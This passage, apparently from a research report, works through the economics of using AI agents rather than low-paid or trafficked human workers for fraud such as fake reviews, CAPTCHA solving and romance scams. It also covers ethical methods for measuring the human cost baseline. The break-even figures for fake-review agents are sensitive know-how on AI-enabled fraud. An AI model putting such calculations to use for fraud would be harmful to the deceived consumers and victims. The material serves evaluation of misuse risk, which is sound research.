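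The agent costs the same as the workers at about 3,000 reviews. If the workers' rate had stayed at 50 cents, the break-even volume would have been 10,000, so the rise in their rate lowers it by about 70%. Above 4,000 reviews a week, only the agent can do the job.

The agent saves no money, however, for a shop that can wait ten weeks. That shop could order 1,000 reviews a week from the workers and pay $5,000 for 10,000 of them, the same as the agent costs. The agent would still save it nine weeks.

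The result also depends on detection and set-up costs. If the website removes enough of the agent's reviews that only half as many survive, each usable one costs 60 cents before set-up. The agent then breaks even with workers at about 3,400 reviews a week, and the patient customer is always better off with workers. But if a coding agent cuts the set-up cost to $200, the shop breaks even at 1,000. An evaluator who tested only one volume, one deadline and one version of the website's defenses would have little idea which of these cases applied.

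### Obtaining the human figures lawfully

To estimate the cost of a scam compound, which they can't run themselves, researchers can buy from the market, train people to stand in for fraud workers, or interview people who have done the work.

Market purchases give real prices, delivery times and failure rates. Earlier purchase experiments show ways to limit the harm. The researchers who bought about 120,000 Twitter accounts had Twitter's permission, and at the median price they would have paid sellers only around $5,000. Researchers who signed up as CAPTCHA workers bought the answers they submitted, so they never solved a puzzle for an attacker themselves. A new study should get legal advice in each country involved, obtain the platform's permission, buy no more than it needs and never use the purchases on real people. It should not buy chat work from romance-scam operations at all, because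 the buyer can't tell whether the person typing is a captive.

Buying labor to measure the baseline can bias the result. Sellers may cheat an unknown customer more readily than a regular one, which would make labor look worse than it is for an established gang. Small orders don't show the volume at which supply runs out. A seller can also advertise human work but use software, as some CAPTCHA services may do.

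Stand-ins allow a controlled comparison in which the AI and the human get the same task, as in Gressel and colleagues' romance-scam experiment. Paskov and colleagues note that researchers often can't recruit the attackers they most want to study, and that stand-ins have different motives and constraints. In the romance-scam experiment, as discussed earlier, the resulting bias could have been in either direction.

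Such experiments usually have to deceive the people who play the targets. The ethics board that approved the romance-scam experiment required the risk to be no greater than that of everyday online messaging, and accepted that the question could not be answered without deception. The researchers screened volunteers for severe distress, set up automatic keyword alerts and read the chats twice a day. Afterwards they told the volunteers about the deception and offered to delete their data.

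Researchers can pay stand-ins fairly and still estimate the cost of badly paid labor. They can measure how long the stand-ins take and how often they succeed, then use the wage criminals pay in the cost formula. This probably overestimates how well cheap workers perform, because lower-paid people may have less skill or try less hard. In the political persuasion experiments, the lowest-paid group was also the least persuasive. Hiring stand-ins who have done low-paid phone or chat work would reduce the overestimate.

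Interviews are the best source on supervision, quotas and punishment, which researchers can't learn about from purchases or stand-ins. Gressel and colleagues found their interviewees through aid organizations, survivor networks and contacts in the field. They spoke only to people who were physically safe and mentally stable enough to take part, and made no recordings. These precautions are proper, but the safety requirement excludes everyone still in danger. People who escaped may also have worked in less secure compounds or left before the latest tools arrived.

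Junior workers also know their own quota better than they know the gang's accounts. To estimate the Myanmar division's staffing, the researchers combined floor plans that trafficking victims sketched with figures that personnel staff confirmed. They had no such check on the insiders' claim that trafficked labor cost less than AI, and whether that claim holds depends heavily on what the workers earned.

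Retail prices and workers' reported pay can together put limits on an operator's costs. The retail price is usually higher than those costs because it includes the seller's profit, while workers' pay is usually lower because it leaves out managers and equipment. DeCaptcher charged customers $2 for CAPTCHA solutions that earned its workers $1. An equally accurate AI solver at $1.50 would have saved customers money, but it might not have saved DeCaptcher any, depending on how much of the remaining $1 was spent on running the service.
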